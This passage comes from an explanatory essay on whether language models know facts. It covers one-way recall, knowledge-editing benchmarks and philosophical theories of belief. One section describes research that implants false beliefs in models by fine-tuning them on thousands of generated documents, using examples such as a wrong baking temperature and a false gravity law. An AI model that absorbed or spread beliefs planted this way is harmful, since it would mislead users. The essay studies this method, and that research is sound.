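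Berglund and colleagues' models had no such opportunity, because they learned by predicting the words of short, separate statements in order. A person studying a pair is in some ways more like a model with the statement in its prompt, and models can reverse statements in their prompts. Lampinen and colleagues have a model write out what follows from a statement before training on it, and this method may therefore be closer to human study than ordinary fine-tuning is.

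Silent rehearsal probably doesn't explain everything, since infants of four or five months can't repeat words to themselves as a student can. Berglund and colleagues also say they know of no ordering effect in people as stark as the one in their models. For a fairer comparison, people could read the same invented facts among other material, without expecting a test, and later name each person from the description.

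## Tests that separate knowing a fact from linking words

A person who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can recall this in both directions. They can also recognise the fact when it is worded differently, answer questions about it in any language they speak, combine it with other things they know, and work out what else would change if the tower moved. Researchers have tested language models on all of these abilities, and the table lists the tests in rough order of difficulty.

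| Test | Example | What passing rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Having no link from these words to "Paris" |
| Rewording | "Which city would you visit to climb the Eiffel Tower?" | A link that works for only one sentence |
| Translation | The same question in Japanese | A link between the words of only one language |
| Combination | "What is the main language of the city with the Eiffel Tower?" | A link that can produce "Paris" but can't serve as a step towards another answer |
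| Revision | Which country the tower is in, after the model learns that it is in Rome | A fact stored separately from the facts that depend on it |

Passing a test rules these things out only if the experimenters have excluded easier ways to reach the answer. A model could answer "French" to the combination question because "Eiffel Tower" and "French" often appear in the same texts, without using the fact that the tower is in Paris.

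Fine-tuning can now easily teach a language model to complete a fact. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language. The model answered more than 99% of direct questions about these facts correctly, but a model that had only memorised the training sentences could do the same.

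### Rewording and translation

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, an early test of models on different wordings of the same fact. The expanded version that Dai and colleagues used in their search for knowledge neurons has roughly nine wordings per fact, according to Niu and colleagues. Such tests often measure *consistency*, the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If a model answers "Paris" to seven of nine wordings and "Lyon" to the other two, 22 of the 36 possible pairs match, so its consistency is 61%. A model that always answered "Lyon" would score 100%, so consistency is informative only alongside accuracy. Saynova and colleagues found that even a consistent and accurate model may be guessing from names.

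Edited facts avoid this problem, since nobody could guess from its name that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. How well an edit carries over to a reworded sentence depends on which part of the sentence changes. According to Niu and colleagues, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that edits carried over to simple paraphrases about 90% of the time. Edits also usually carried over to other names for the subject in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023). After an edit about the musician Prince, for example, the researchers asked about "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy on such questions was at least 86.8% for every model and editing method they report.

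Niu and colleagues found worse results with synonyms. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia", the medical term. ROME computes its key at the last token of the subject, so a synonym that ends differently may not activate the edit.

They also tested 568 edits to people's fields of work. For example, after changing the field of the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras to linguistics, they checked whether the model gave "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher" as his occupation. ROME made nearly all of the edits successfully in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, but the models did much worse on the occupations.

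Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes Anthropic's research into how Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model of 2024, processes translations of the same prompt. The model used similar *circuits*, the chains of internal features that lead from a prompt to an answer, in all three languages tested. This is evidence against a completely separate set of links for each language, but it doesn't show how often a model gives the same answer in different languages.

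Correct answers in several languages would also be weak evidence, on their own, that a model knows a fact. Pretraining text in every major language includes the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model could learn a separate string association in each. A stricter test would be to teach a model an invented fact in one language and ask about it in another.

### Combining two facts

To test whether a model can combine facts, researchers usually ask two-hop questions, which require one fact to identify a person or thing and a second fact about it. They tell the model to answer without writing out its reasoning, because if it first wrote "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", that fact would be in its context and only an ordinary question about Paris would remain.

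Balesni and colleagues taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, invented facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

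The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure answer probabilities, the correct answer was no more probable than a random answer from another question.

One possible reason is that the facts were in the wrong layers. A model has to identify Hay before it can look up where she was born, so if it finds Hay's name in layer 20 but her birthplace is stored in layer 10, it has already passed the layer it needs. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into higher ones, but accuracy remained close to chance. Training the model to represent "Hay"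 internally when it read "Russ's spouse" didn't help with new questions either.

The models did better when both facts were in the prompt or in the same training document. The training-document result is weaker evidence that the models combine facts, because a document that mentions Russ before Showing can teach a model to link the two directly.

In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only one of the two facts. For instance, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. To answer, the model had to use its existing knowledge that Martin Odersky created Scala. Over 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had always combined two facts when it knew both,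 it would have scored about 64% (0.99 × 0.65), so it seems to have managed this roughly a third of the time. The fictional people weren't in the pretraining data, so the model can't have learned the answers from texts that mentioned both the person and the answer.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because the model learns two separate representations of Hay, one for her role as the answer to a question about Russ and another for her role as the subject of a question about her birthplace. Wang and Sun explain the reversal curse in much the same way. Balesni and colleagues don't explain why combination worked better with Scala, but the reason could be that pretraining texts mention Scala many times in both roles.

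Models can also combine real facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces this answer through an internal representation of Texas. The researchers could also manipulate that representation to test whether the model uses it to find the answer, since it might represent Texas whenever it reads "Dallas". If the model does use it, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to "Sacramento". Balesni and colleagues note that the model also had circuits that took a shortcut to the answer, so it seems to use both methods at once.

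Scores on real facts are hard to interpret because a model can reach the right answer through a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because many texts mention the country along with Johansson, or because it is a common answer. The researchers therefore leave out questions if the person or thing first named in the question might have appeared together with the answer in the training data.

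Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop* uses questions that make such shortcuts unlikely, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts would mention radon because of Tesla's age, and knowing only that most people die between 60 and 90 would still leave about 30 elements to choose from. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Both companies have since released newer models. The scores suggest that language models can combine facts immediately, but not reliably.

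### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

If a fact changes, facts that depend on it should change too. Cohen and colleagues call these changes *ripple effects* and built the RippleEdits benchmark to test them. The next table applies most of their criteria to an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome.

| Question after the edit | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy (was France) | Logical generalisation, since Rome is in Italy |
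| What is the main language of the city where it stands? | Italian (was French) | Combination with a fact about Rome |
| In which city is the tower that Stephen Sauvestre designed? | Rome (was Paris) | Combination with a fact about Sauvestre |
| Where is *La dame de fer*, the "Iron Lady"? | Rome (was Paris) | Another name for the tower |
| How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | 330 metres, as before | Facts about the tower that should stay the same |

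Another criterion applies when a subject can have several objects. If an edit gives Prince a new brother, for example, the model should still know about his sister.

Other questions have no clear correct answer. If someone took the tower apart last year and rebuilt it in Rome, it was still built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. If it had always been in Rome, its history would be quite different. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't settle which of these is true, so an edited model that still calls the tower a symbol of France hasn't clearly made a mistake. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem with an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 basketball award to Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether the edited model should now also say that Jordan's team never reached the finals that year.

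RippleEdits limits this problem by testing only facts that are one or two steps from the edit and follow from explicit rules. It covers recently changed facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only related questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and the edited models' average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. The table below gives GPT-2 XL's percentage accuracy, averaged over the three sets of facts.

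| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Combination with a fact about the new object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Combination with a fact about another subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Facts about the same subject that should not change | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row is the most surprising. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL answered only 37.6% of these questions correctly, although it had answered them all correctly before and none of the answers should have changed. The neighbourhood score that Meng and colleagues used couldn't have detected this damage, because it tests facts about other subjects.

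*ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the most challenging kind of ripple effect, which fits the results for ROME and MEMIT but not MEND. Logical generalisation is especially hard for popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for random facts but only 5.5% for popular subjects, so an edit to a fact about the Eiffel Tower would probably score poorly. Some of the test questions also reverse the edited fact. If an edit gives Prince a new brother, for example, that brother should also have Prince as a sibling, but ROME changes only one direction.

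Cohen and colleagues examined 200 mistakes that LLaMA-7B made after ROME edits. The model gave the original answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45%, it wrote something like "unknown", and in the remaining 34.5% it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

Models did much better when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question and did not change the model's weights. With this method, LLaMA-7B scored 29 points higher on average than it did after ROME edits, and GPT-3 averaged between 77.7% and 90.3% on the three sets. LLaMA-7B could work out many consequences that it missed after a ROME edit, so those failures must come at least partly from the editing method.

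Nishi and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage. They trained a small transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, and found that its internal representations also formed rings. Editing one fact with Meng and colleagues' method distorted the arrangement of many other entities, and the distortion was greater when the edit moved an entity further round the ring. They found similar distortions in Llama and Mamba models after editing facts about the days of the week. An edit can therefore disturb the structure that a model would need to work out the edit's consequences.

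Researchers still use RippleEdits, but its scores are hard to compare between methods. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the diffusion models scored within or above the range of two left-to-right models. But between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits in that test worked, depending on the model and method, so the averages cover different facts.

### Facts implanted with documents

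Training on many documents seems to change what a model believes more thoroughly than editing does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles and textbook passages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and a prompt written to make the claim convincing.

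They measured *belief depth* in three ways. The first was whether the model used the claim in other tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. After document training or prompting, models usually applied the claim unless it was obviously false, but after AlphaEdit they usually did not.

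The second measure was whether the belief survived a challenge. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Beliefs from prompting often did not last, while those from document training usually did, and the model sometimes defended them. Giving a different model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason before answering made little difference.

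The third measure compared the model's internal representations of the claims with those of true statements. In most cases, a classifier trained on other true and false statements labeled the implanted claims as true after document training or prompting. Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test in Llama 3.1 8B, training classifiers to separate implanted false claims from true statements, both implanted and ordinary. These classifiers detected most of the false claims, but failed on all those about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of five plausible claims about earlier events. A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim, since the documents also had an unusual style.

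This is much better evidence of revision than the scores for ROME, but it has two weaknesses. Before generating the documents, Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including some of the claim's consequences. The model may therefore have read some of these consequences instead of working them out. The judge also skipped ambiguous answers, so the scores don't measure how often the model gave one.

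The beliefs weren't always consistent either. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square) used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find errors in a text that stated the law, the model correctly identified the law as false.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to get similar results without training a separate model for each claim. It trains one model on documents about many claims, each with its claim stated at the start, so that the model learns to treat whatever claim appears there as true. The model believed new claims more strongly than an ordinary model given the same prompt, but less strongly than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim. It also tended to abandon a claim when someone argued against it over several turns.

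### Whether MLPs hold knowledge or patterns of words

Niu and colleagues think MLP weights hold patterns of word use instead of knowledge, partly because of the grammar neurons they found in BERT. Switching off the neuron for "these" and "those" also made words such as "two", "both" and "several" less probable, which suggests that the neuron is for plurals. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually appears with plural nouns but can describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together as well as a rule of grammar.

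Switching off the neurons also changed few of BERT's choices between pairs like "that" and "those", at most 5.2%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the facts. Causal tracing gave a further reason for doubt, because the division between early MLPs and late attention that Meng and colleagues had found for facts didn't appear for grammatical agreement or for some individual facts.

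Niu and colleagues' symmetry test uses capitals, because countries and capitals normally match one to one. They used ROME to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Across 937 such edits, some starting from the country and some from the city, ROME inserted the new fact at least 96% of the time, but the reversed statement changed to match much less often. They conclude that ROME changes links between particular words, because a change in knowledge should carry over to reversed statements and synonyms.

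The symmetry test is a weak basis for that conclusion. ROME adds a link in one direction, so the model would fail the reverse question even if it had originally stored the fact in both directions. The test also requires the model to give Canada a higher probability than Italy after "Rome is the capital of". But the new fact doesn't rule out Rome still being the capital of Italy, so a person who accepted it might reasonably give either answer.

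The grammar results don't settle the matter either, because the same weights could hold both facts and patterns of grammar. The experiment with Scala is also hard to explain by word patterns alone, because the model had to use one fact to find another. Llama 3 8B had never been trained on a text that linked a particular fictional person to Martin Odersky, yet it sometimes gave his name when asked who had created that person's favourite programming language.

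That result concerns the whole network, but Niu and colleagues' claim is only about its MLP weights. They recommend studying complete circuits, including attention, to understand how models produce facts. So they could be right about MLP weights even if the network as a whole knows some facts.

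## What accounts of knowledge and belief require of a model

Whether a model knows a fact that it recalls in only one direction depends partly on what knowledge and belief are, and philosophers disagree about both. We can apply their accounts to a single case, based on one of the invented facts that Berglund and colleagues used. Suppose a model was trained on many sentences that call Daphne Barrington the director of *A Journey Through Time*, all with her name first, and on nothing else about her. It describes her correctly when asked who she is, but when asked who directed the film, it is no more likely to give her name than any other.

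Barrington is fictitious, and nobody can know something false, so let us assume that she exists, that she alone directed the film, and that whoever wrote the training sentences knew this. The last assumption matters because GPT-4 made up the claim for the experiment. If the claim had happened to be true, a model that learned it would have been right only by luck.

### Five definitions of knowledge

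*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. In the paper's basic sense of belief, a model *believes* a statement if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives. The table simplifies the definitions.

| Definition | What it takes for a model to know a fact |
|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | The model believes the fact and everything that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it |
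| Justified true belief | The model believes the fact, and something justifies the belief, such as a training text or sound reasoning |
| Knowledge bank | The model's store of knowledge includes the fact |
| Intellectual virtue | The model believes the fact, and does so only because it aims at the truth |
| Predictive knowledge | The model probably believes the fact and the relevant things that follow from it |

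Fierro and colleagues use answers from Llama 3 8B to show how the definitions differ. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model doesn't have coherent true belief. It does have justified true belief, since it correctly explained step by step why platypuses are mammals. Fierro and colleagues also credit it with predictive knowledge, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about most mammals. Many people would probably give the same answers, so the coherence definition may be too strict for people as well.

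On that definition, from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, the Barrington model clearly lacks knowledge. If Barrington is the film's director, then the film's director is Barrington, but the model doesn't believe the second statement. It may not even meet the basic condition for belief, because the result depends on which alternatives we compare. The model strongly prefers the true statement when we keep her name and vary the description, but has no preference when we keep the description and vary the name. Petroni and colleagues' test varied only the object of each triple, so the model would have passed it.

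Justified true belief is easier to achieve. Fierro and colleagues accept a belief as justified if researchers can trace it to training text that unambiguously states the fact, as they can here. Their formal definition doesn't require the model to believe what follows from the fact. By this definition, the model knows that Barrington directed the film, at least if the forward answer is enough for belief. Philosophers who think believers must be able to give their own reasons would disagree, because the researchers, not the model, can point to the source.

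The knowledge bank definition loosely follows Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief and other conditions. In its simplest version, a model knows whatever it outputs, so if the Barrington model also named somebody else as the director, it would know two incompatible things. A better version would require a separate part of the network that holds only knowledge, but Fierro and colleagues know of no one who has found one, and they recommend using other definitions.

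Linda Zagzebski's virtue account is meant to exclude lucky cases. Suppose John sees a dog that looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. A real sheep is standing in the field out of sight, so his belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right only by accident. For a language model, a modest version of the virtue test would require evidence that it recalled the fact instead of guessing. The forward answer passes this test because nothing in Barrington's name suggests the film. A stricter version would require the model to have accepted the training sentences because it recognised them as reliable. There is no sign of this, since Berglund and colleagues' models learned equally well from false sentences.

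Whether a model has predictive knowledge, a definition Fierro and colleagues base on J. L. Austin's work, depends on which consequences of a statement are relevant. They suggest that a model should believe such consequences with a probability above, say, 95%. A model that missed only the reverse statement would pass if there were 40 equally relevant consequences, because it would believe 97.5% of them, but would fail with ten, because it would believe only 90%. For someone looking up directors by film title, only the reverse statement is relevant.

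### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated informal versions of the definitions on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the figures reported in the paper's text, counting 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
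|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge bank | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive knowledge | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The Barrington model has the best claim to knowledge under the two most popular definitions, virtue and justification. But the survey is a poor guide to what people think of the coherence definition, because the researchers left its requirement about consequences out of the question. They also think the word "useful" in their description of predictive knowledge may have put some people off.

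When asked whether language models know anything now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought that language models could know things in theory. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. The researchers found their respondents through mailing lists and personal contacts, and the survey dates from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages may not represent either profession today.

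### Belief as what makes sense of behaviour

Most of these definitions include belief, which is itself controversial. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. We take this stance towards a chess program when we expect it to move its queen because it "believes" the queen is in danger and "wants" to win.

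Donald Davidson started from the problem of interpreting a speaker whose language we don't know. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains, he thought we have to begin by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. He also thought that beliefs have to form a largely coherent system, so an isolated "belief" that fit with no others would not be a belief.

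Interpretationists treat behaviour in many different situations as the evidence for a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) based a test on this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked how probable something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

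They then checked whether a single number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x), and α and β are numbers fitted to each question. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If α is 1.39 and β is 2, for example, the model says yes 20% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third, and 80% of the time when z is 0.5.

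Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet. This is good evidence that the idea of belief helps predict how leading models behave. But the prompts contained the information about each case, so the experiment didn't test recall of facts learned in training.

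The Barrington model would be harder to describe with one number. Its answers to questions about her suggest a strong belief that she directed the film, while its answers about the film's director suggest no such belief. An interpreter could predict its answers better by assuming only that it can recall the film from her name. A question such as "Did Daphne Barrington direct *A Journey Through Time*?" could hide this limitation, because it includes her name and the model could recall the film from that. Whether an interpretationist would attribute the belief to the model therefore depends on how many of the questions require it to produce her name, and on how accurately the belief must predict its answers to count as predicting them "well enough".

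*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the theory. Under *pure* interpretationism, a system has a belief if we can interpret it as having one, which might mean that even thermometers have beliefs. Under *supplemented* interpretationism, the system must also meet some background condition, which could be that it reaches its answers in a suitable way.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to a model together with its current text, instead of to the model in general. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and found that about half of the variation in the models' stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before the question. With the Barrington sentence in its prompt, the model can answer in both directions, so on this view it could fully believe in one conversation that Barrington directed the film,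 and not believe it in another.

### Belief as a set of tendencies

*Dispositionalists* identify a belief with a set of tendencies. Someone who believes that a shop is closed on Mondays will tend to say so when asked, go there on another day, and feel surprised to find it open on a Monday. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a person has a belief if their tendencies match the pattern typical of that belief closely enough.

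When a person has only some of the tendencies, Schwitzgebel thinks it can be wrong to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. Gradual forgetting produces such *in-between* cases. A woman who once knew a former neighbour's surname may no longer recall it but still recognise it on an envelope. We can describe what she can and can't do, and there need be no further fact about whether she still believes it was his name.

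The Barrington model is a good candidate for an in-between case. It can generate correct statements of what Barrington directed, in various wordings. It could probably also pick her name from a list when asked who directed the film, as Lin and colleagues' models usually could after similar training. But it cannot produce her name when the question gives only the film. A dispositionalist would count all these results as evidence and none as decisive on its own. The failure to produce her name is still a serious gap, because the typical pattern is based on people, and a person who believes that Barrington directed the film can ordinarily name its director.

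*Wide* dispositionalists also count tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise at finding the shop open. On their view, it matters whether the model is conscious, which a recall test can't show. *Narrow* dispositionalists leave these tendencies out. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that every viable theory of the narrow kind, and every viable interpretationist theory, implies that language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs. That conclusion doesn't specify which beliefs they have, so someone could accept it and still doubt that the Barrington model believes this fact.

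### Belief as an inner representation

If *representationalism* is correct, behaviour alone cannot show that a system has beliefs. On Jerry Fodor's version, a system believes something when it has an inner representation with that content, rather like a sentence in a language of thought, and that representation plays the right part in the system's reasoning and action. Schwitzgebel, cited in *AI Wellbeing*, remarked in 2011 that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism.

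Ned Block's imaginary machine, often called Blockhead, shows how representationalism differs from pure interpretationism. Blockhead seems intelligent, but it only looks up each reply in an enormous table of inputs and responses. A pure interpretationist would apparently have to say that it has beliefs, while a representationalist can deny it. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether the behaviour of real models comes partly from processing representations, as in biological cognition, or entirely from memorisation and table look-up. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Yetman and Williams think that an internal feature represents something only if it helps to cause the model's behaviour concerning that thing, and the way the model uses the feature explains the model's success.

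A representationalist would therefore look for evidence inside the Barrington model. Experimenters could try to find a feature for Barrington and a link from it to the film, then change one of them and see whether the forward answer changed as expected. If it did, the model would have more than an unanalysed string of words. But the link might represent only what to recall about Barrington, rather than the whole fact that she directed the film. Representationalism also leaves room for a belief that the model has but cannot retrieve from the film's title, just as a printed telephone directory contains the owner of every listed number but is of little use to someone who has only the number.

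### Criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria for recognising beliefs inside a language model. They look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They prefer this to studying behaviour alone because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work as well on models. For example, an economist can pay someone for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not be motivated by it.

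They list four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: It should be right about settled facts that the model ought to have learned.
- *Coherence*: It should be logically consistent and give the same result for sentences with the same meaning.
- *Uniformity*: It should mark truth in the same way whatever the subject.
- *Use*: The model should rely on it, so that reversing the mark makes its answers worse.

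Existing methods have had trouble with these criteria. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to use a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The classifiers were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy dropped to 40–60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negative statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The classifiers had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements. Marks and Tegmark found that even positive and negative statements about cities could have different directions of truth in a model's activations, which is some evidence against uniformity.

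Coherence seems the most relevant to the Barrington model. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model should have the same belief about "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", since both describe one state of affairs. But a classifier reads the model's activations after the model has processed a whole sentence. "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" and "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington" both include Barrington's name, so the model might recall the film from her name and mark both as true. The model could then pass the coherence test and still fail the reverse query.

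In that case, the model would have the representation but fail to use it when the question left out her name. Researchers could check this by training a classifier on other facts and applying it to both sentences about Barrington.

Philosophers also distinguish *occurrent* beliefs, which are currently active, from *dispositional* ones, which a person has even when asleep or thinking about something else. Beckmann notes that work on beliefs in language models, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's, has concentrated on the occurrent kind. He tentatively suggests that occurrent beliefs correspond to features in a model's activations, and dispositional beliefs to associations stored in its weights. For example, the association between Michael Jordan and basketball remains in the weights while the model processes a recipe.

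On Beckmann's suggestion, the Barrington model has a dispositional belief that becomes occurrent when Barrington's name appears. But the film's title doesn't activate it, whereas a dispositional belief about who directed a film ordinarily comes to mind when someone mentions either the director or the film. We could say that the model has the belief with only one trigger, or that its weights merely let it form the belief whenever it reads her name. Beckmann leaves the details to future work.

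### Factual recall as understanding

Beckmann and Queloz ask what language models understand rather than what they believe. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected and distinguish three levels. *Conceptual understanding* requires a feature that unites different descriptions of the same thing. *State-of-the-world understanding* requires connections between such features that reflect facts. *Principled understanding* requires a compact rule that replaces many memorised facts.

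They place factual recall at the middle level and call it *static*, because training fixes the connections. Understanding of the state of the world can also be *dynamic*, as in their example of Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Although the model had never seen a board, classifiers could read the state of every square from its activations almost perfectly. When researchers changed its representation of a square, it chose moves that were legal on the altered board. The model's representation of the board changed with every move, unlike the Jordan association. In a version trained on championship games, distant squares also influenced which move the model chose, which suggests that it used many facts about the board together.

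The Barrington model has at most a static connection from Barrington to the film. That may be enough for a limited kind of understanding, if the model has a feature for her and hasn't just memorised her name. But if understanding is a grasp of connections, it matters that the model can get from Barrington to the film but not from the film to Barrington. A model that had learned a general rule for reversing facts would come closer to principled understanding, since it could apply the rule to facts it had seen in only one order. Wang and Sun's models seem to have learned such a rule, but only when each entity had its own vector.

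### Thinking a different thought

The reversal curse can seem related to two well-known ideas about the structure of thought. One is the *generality constraint*. Gareth Evans argued in 1982 that anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, and that *b* is F, provided they have the concepts involved. For example, if you can think that John is happy and that Mary is tall, you must also be able to think that Mary is happy.

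Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related claim about *systematicity* in 1988. They observed that people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and explained this by saying that thoughts are built from parts that can be rearranged. They argued that a neural network could be wired to represent one of these thoughts without the other, so the design of such networks didn't explain why people who have one ability also have the other.

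Neither idea directly concerns the reversal curse, as the following examples show.

| Original statement | Same fact in another order | Different thought |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | The person who loves Mary is John | Mary loves John |
| Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time* | The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington | Daphne Barrington is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" |

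Evans, Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with the last column. They required only that a thinker be able to have the other thought, not believe it, and "Mary loves John" may well be false. The reversal curse concerns the middle column, where the second statement must be true if the first one is. It is also a failure to recall something rather than to understand it. When the prompt contains a statement about Barrington, the model can answer questions about it in either direction, and it could presumably do the same with the false statement that she composed "Abyssal Melodies".

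Conversely, a model could pass a crude test of reversal and fail a test of systematicity. If it had only linked "John" and "Mary" in both directions, it could recall either name from the other, but it would confuse "John loves Mary" with "Mary loves John". Coda-Forno and colleagues checked their repaired models for this mistake and did not find it.

The generality constraint may still bear indirectly on the Barrington model. Evans thought that a person uses the same ability to think of John in every thought about him. If Wang and Sun are right that reading a name and producing it can involve unrelated representations, the Barrington model may lack a single ability to think of Barrington, which would explain why it fails to name her. But a model with one stable representation of her could fail in the same way if it had no link from the film to that representation, so the reverse query alone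 can't show which is the case.

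## The argument from one-way recall to lack of knowledge

One-way recall looks like a reason to deny that a model knows the facts it can state. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. "A is B" and "B is A" state one fact.
2. Anyone who knows a fact can, other things being equal, use it starting from either side.
3. A model trained on "A is B" cannot use the fact starting from B.
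4. The cause is a look-up that runs only one way, not a passing lapse.
5. So the model has an association between A and B, and does not know the fact.

The argument needs the premise about the cause because of the words "other things being equal". A tired person may fail to recall a name they know, so the argument has to show that the model's failure is of a different kind.

Much of this argument comes from Berglund and colleagues, who point out that identity is symmetrical, so B is A whenever A is B. They also assume that anyone who learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space could say who the first woman in space was. But they conclude only that models fail to make a basic deduction during training. They don't deny that the model knows the fact in the direction it was trained on.

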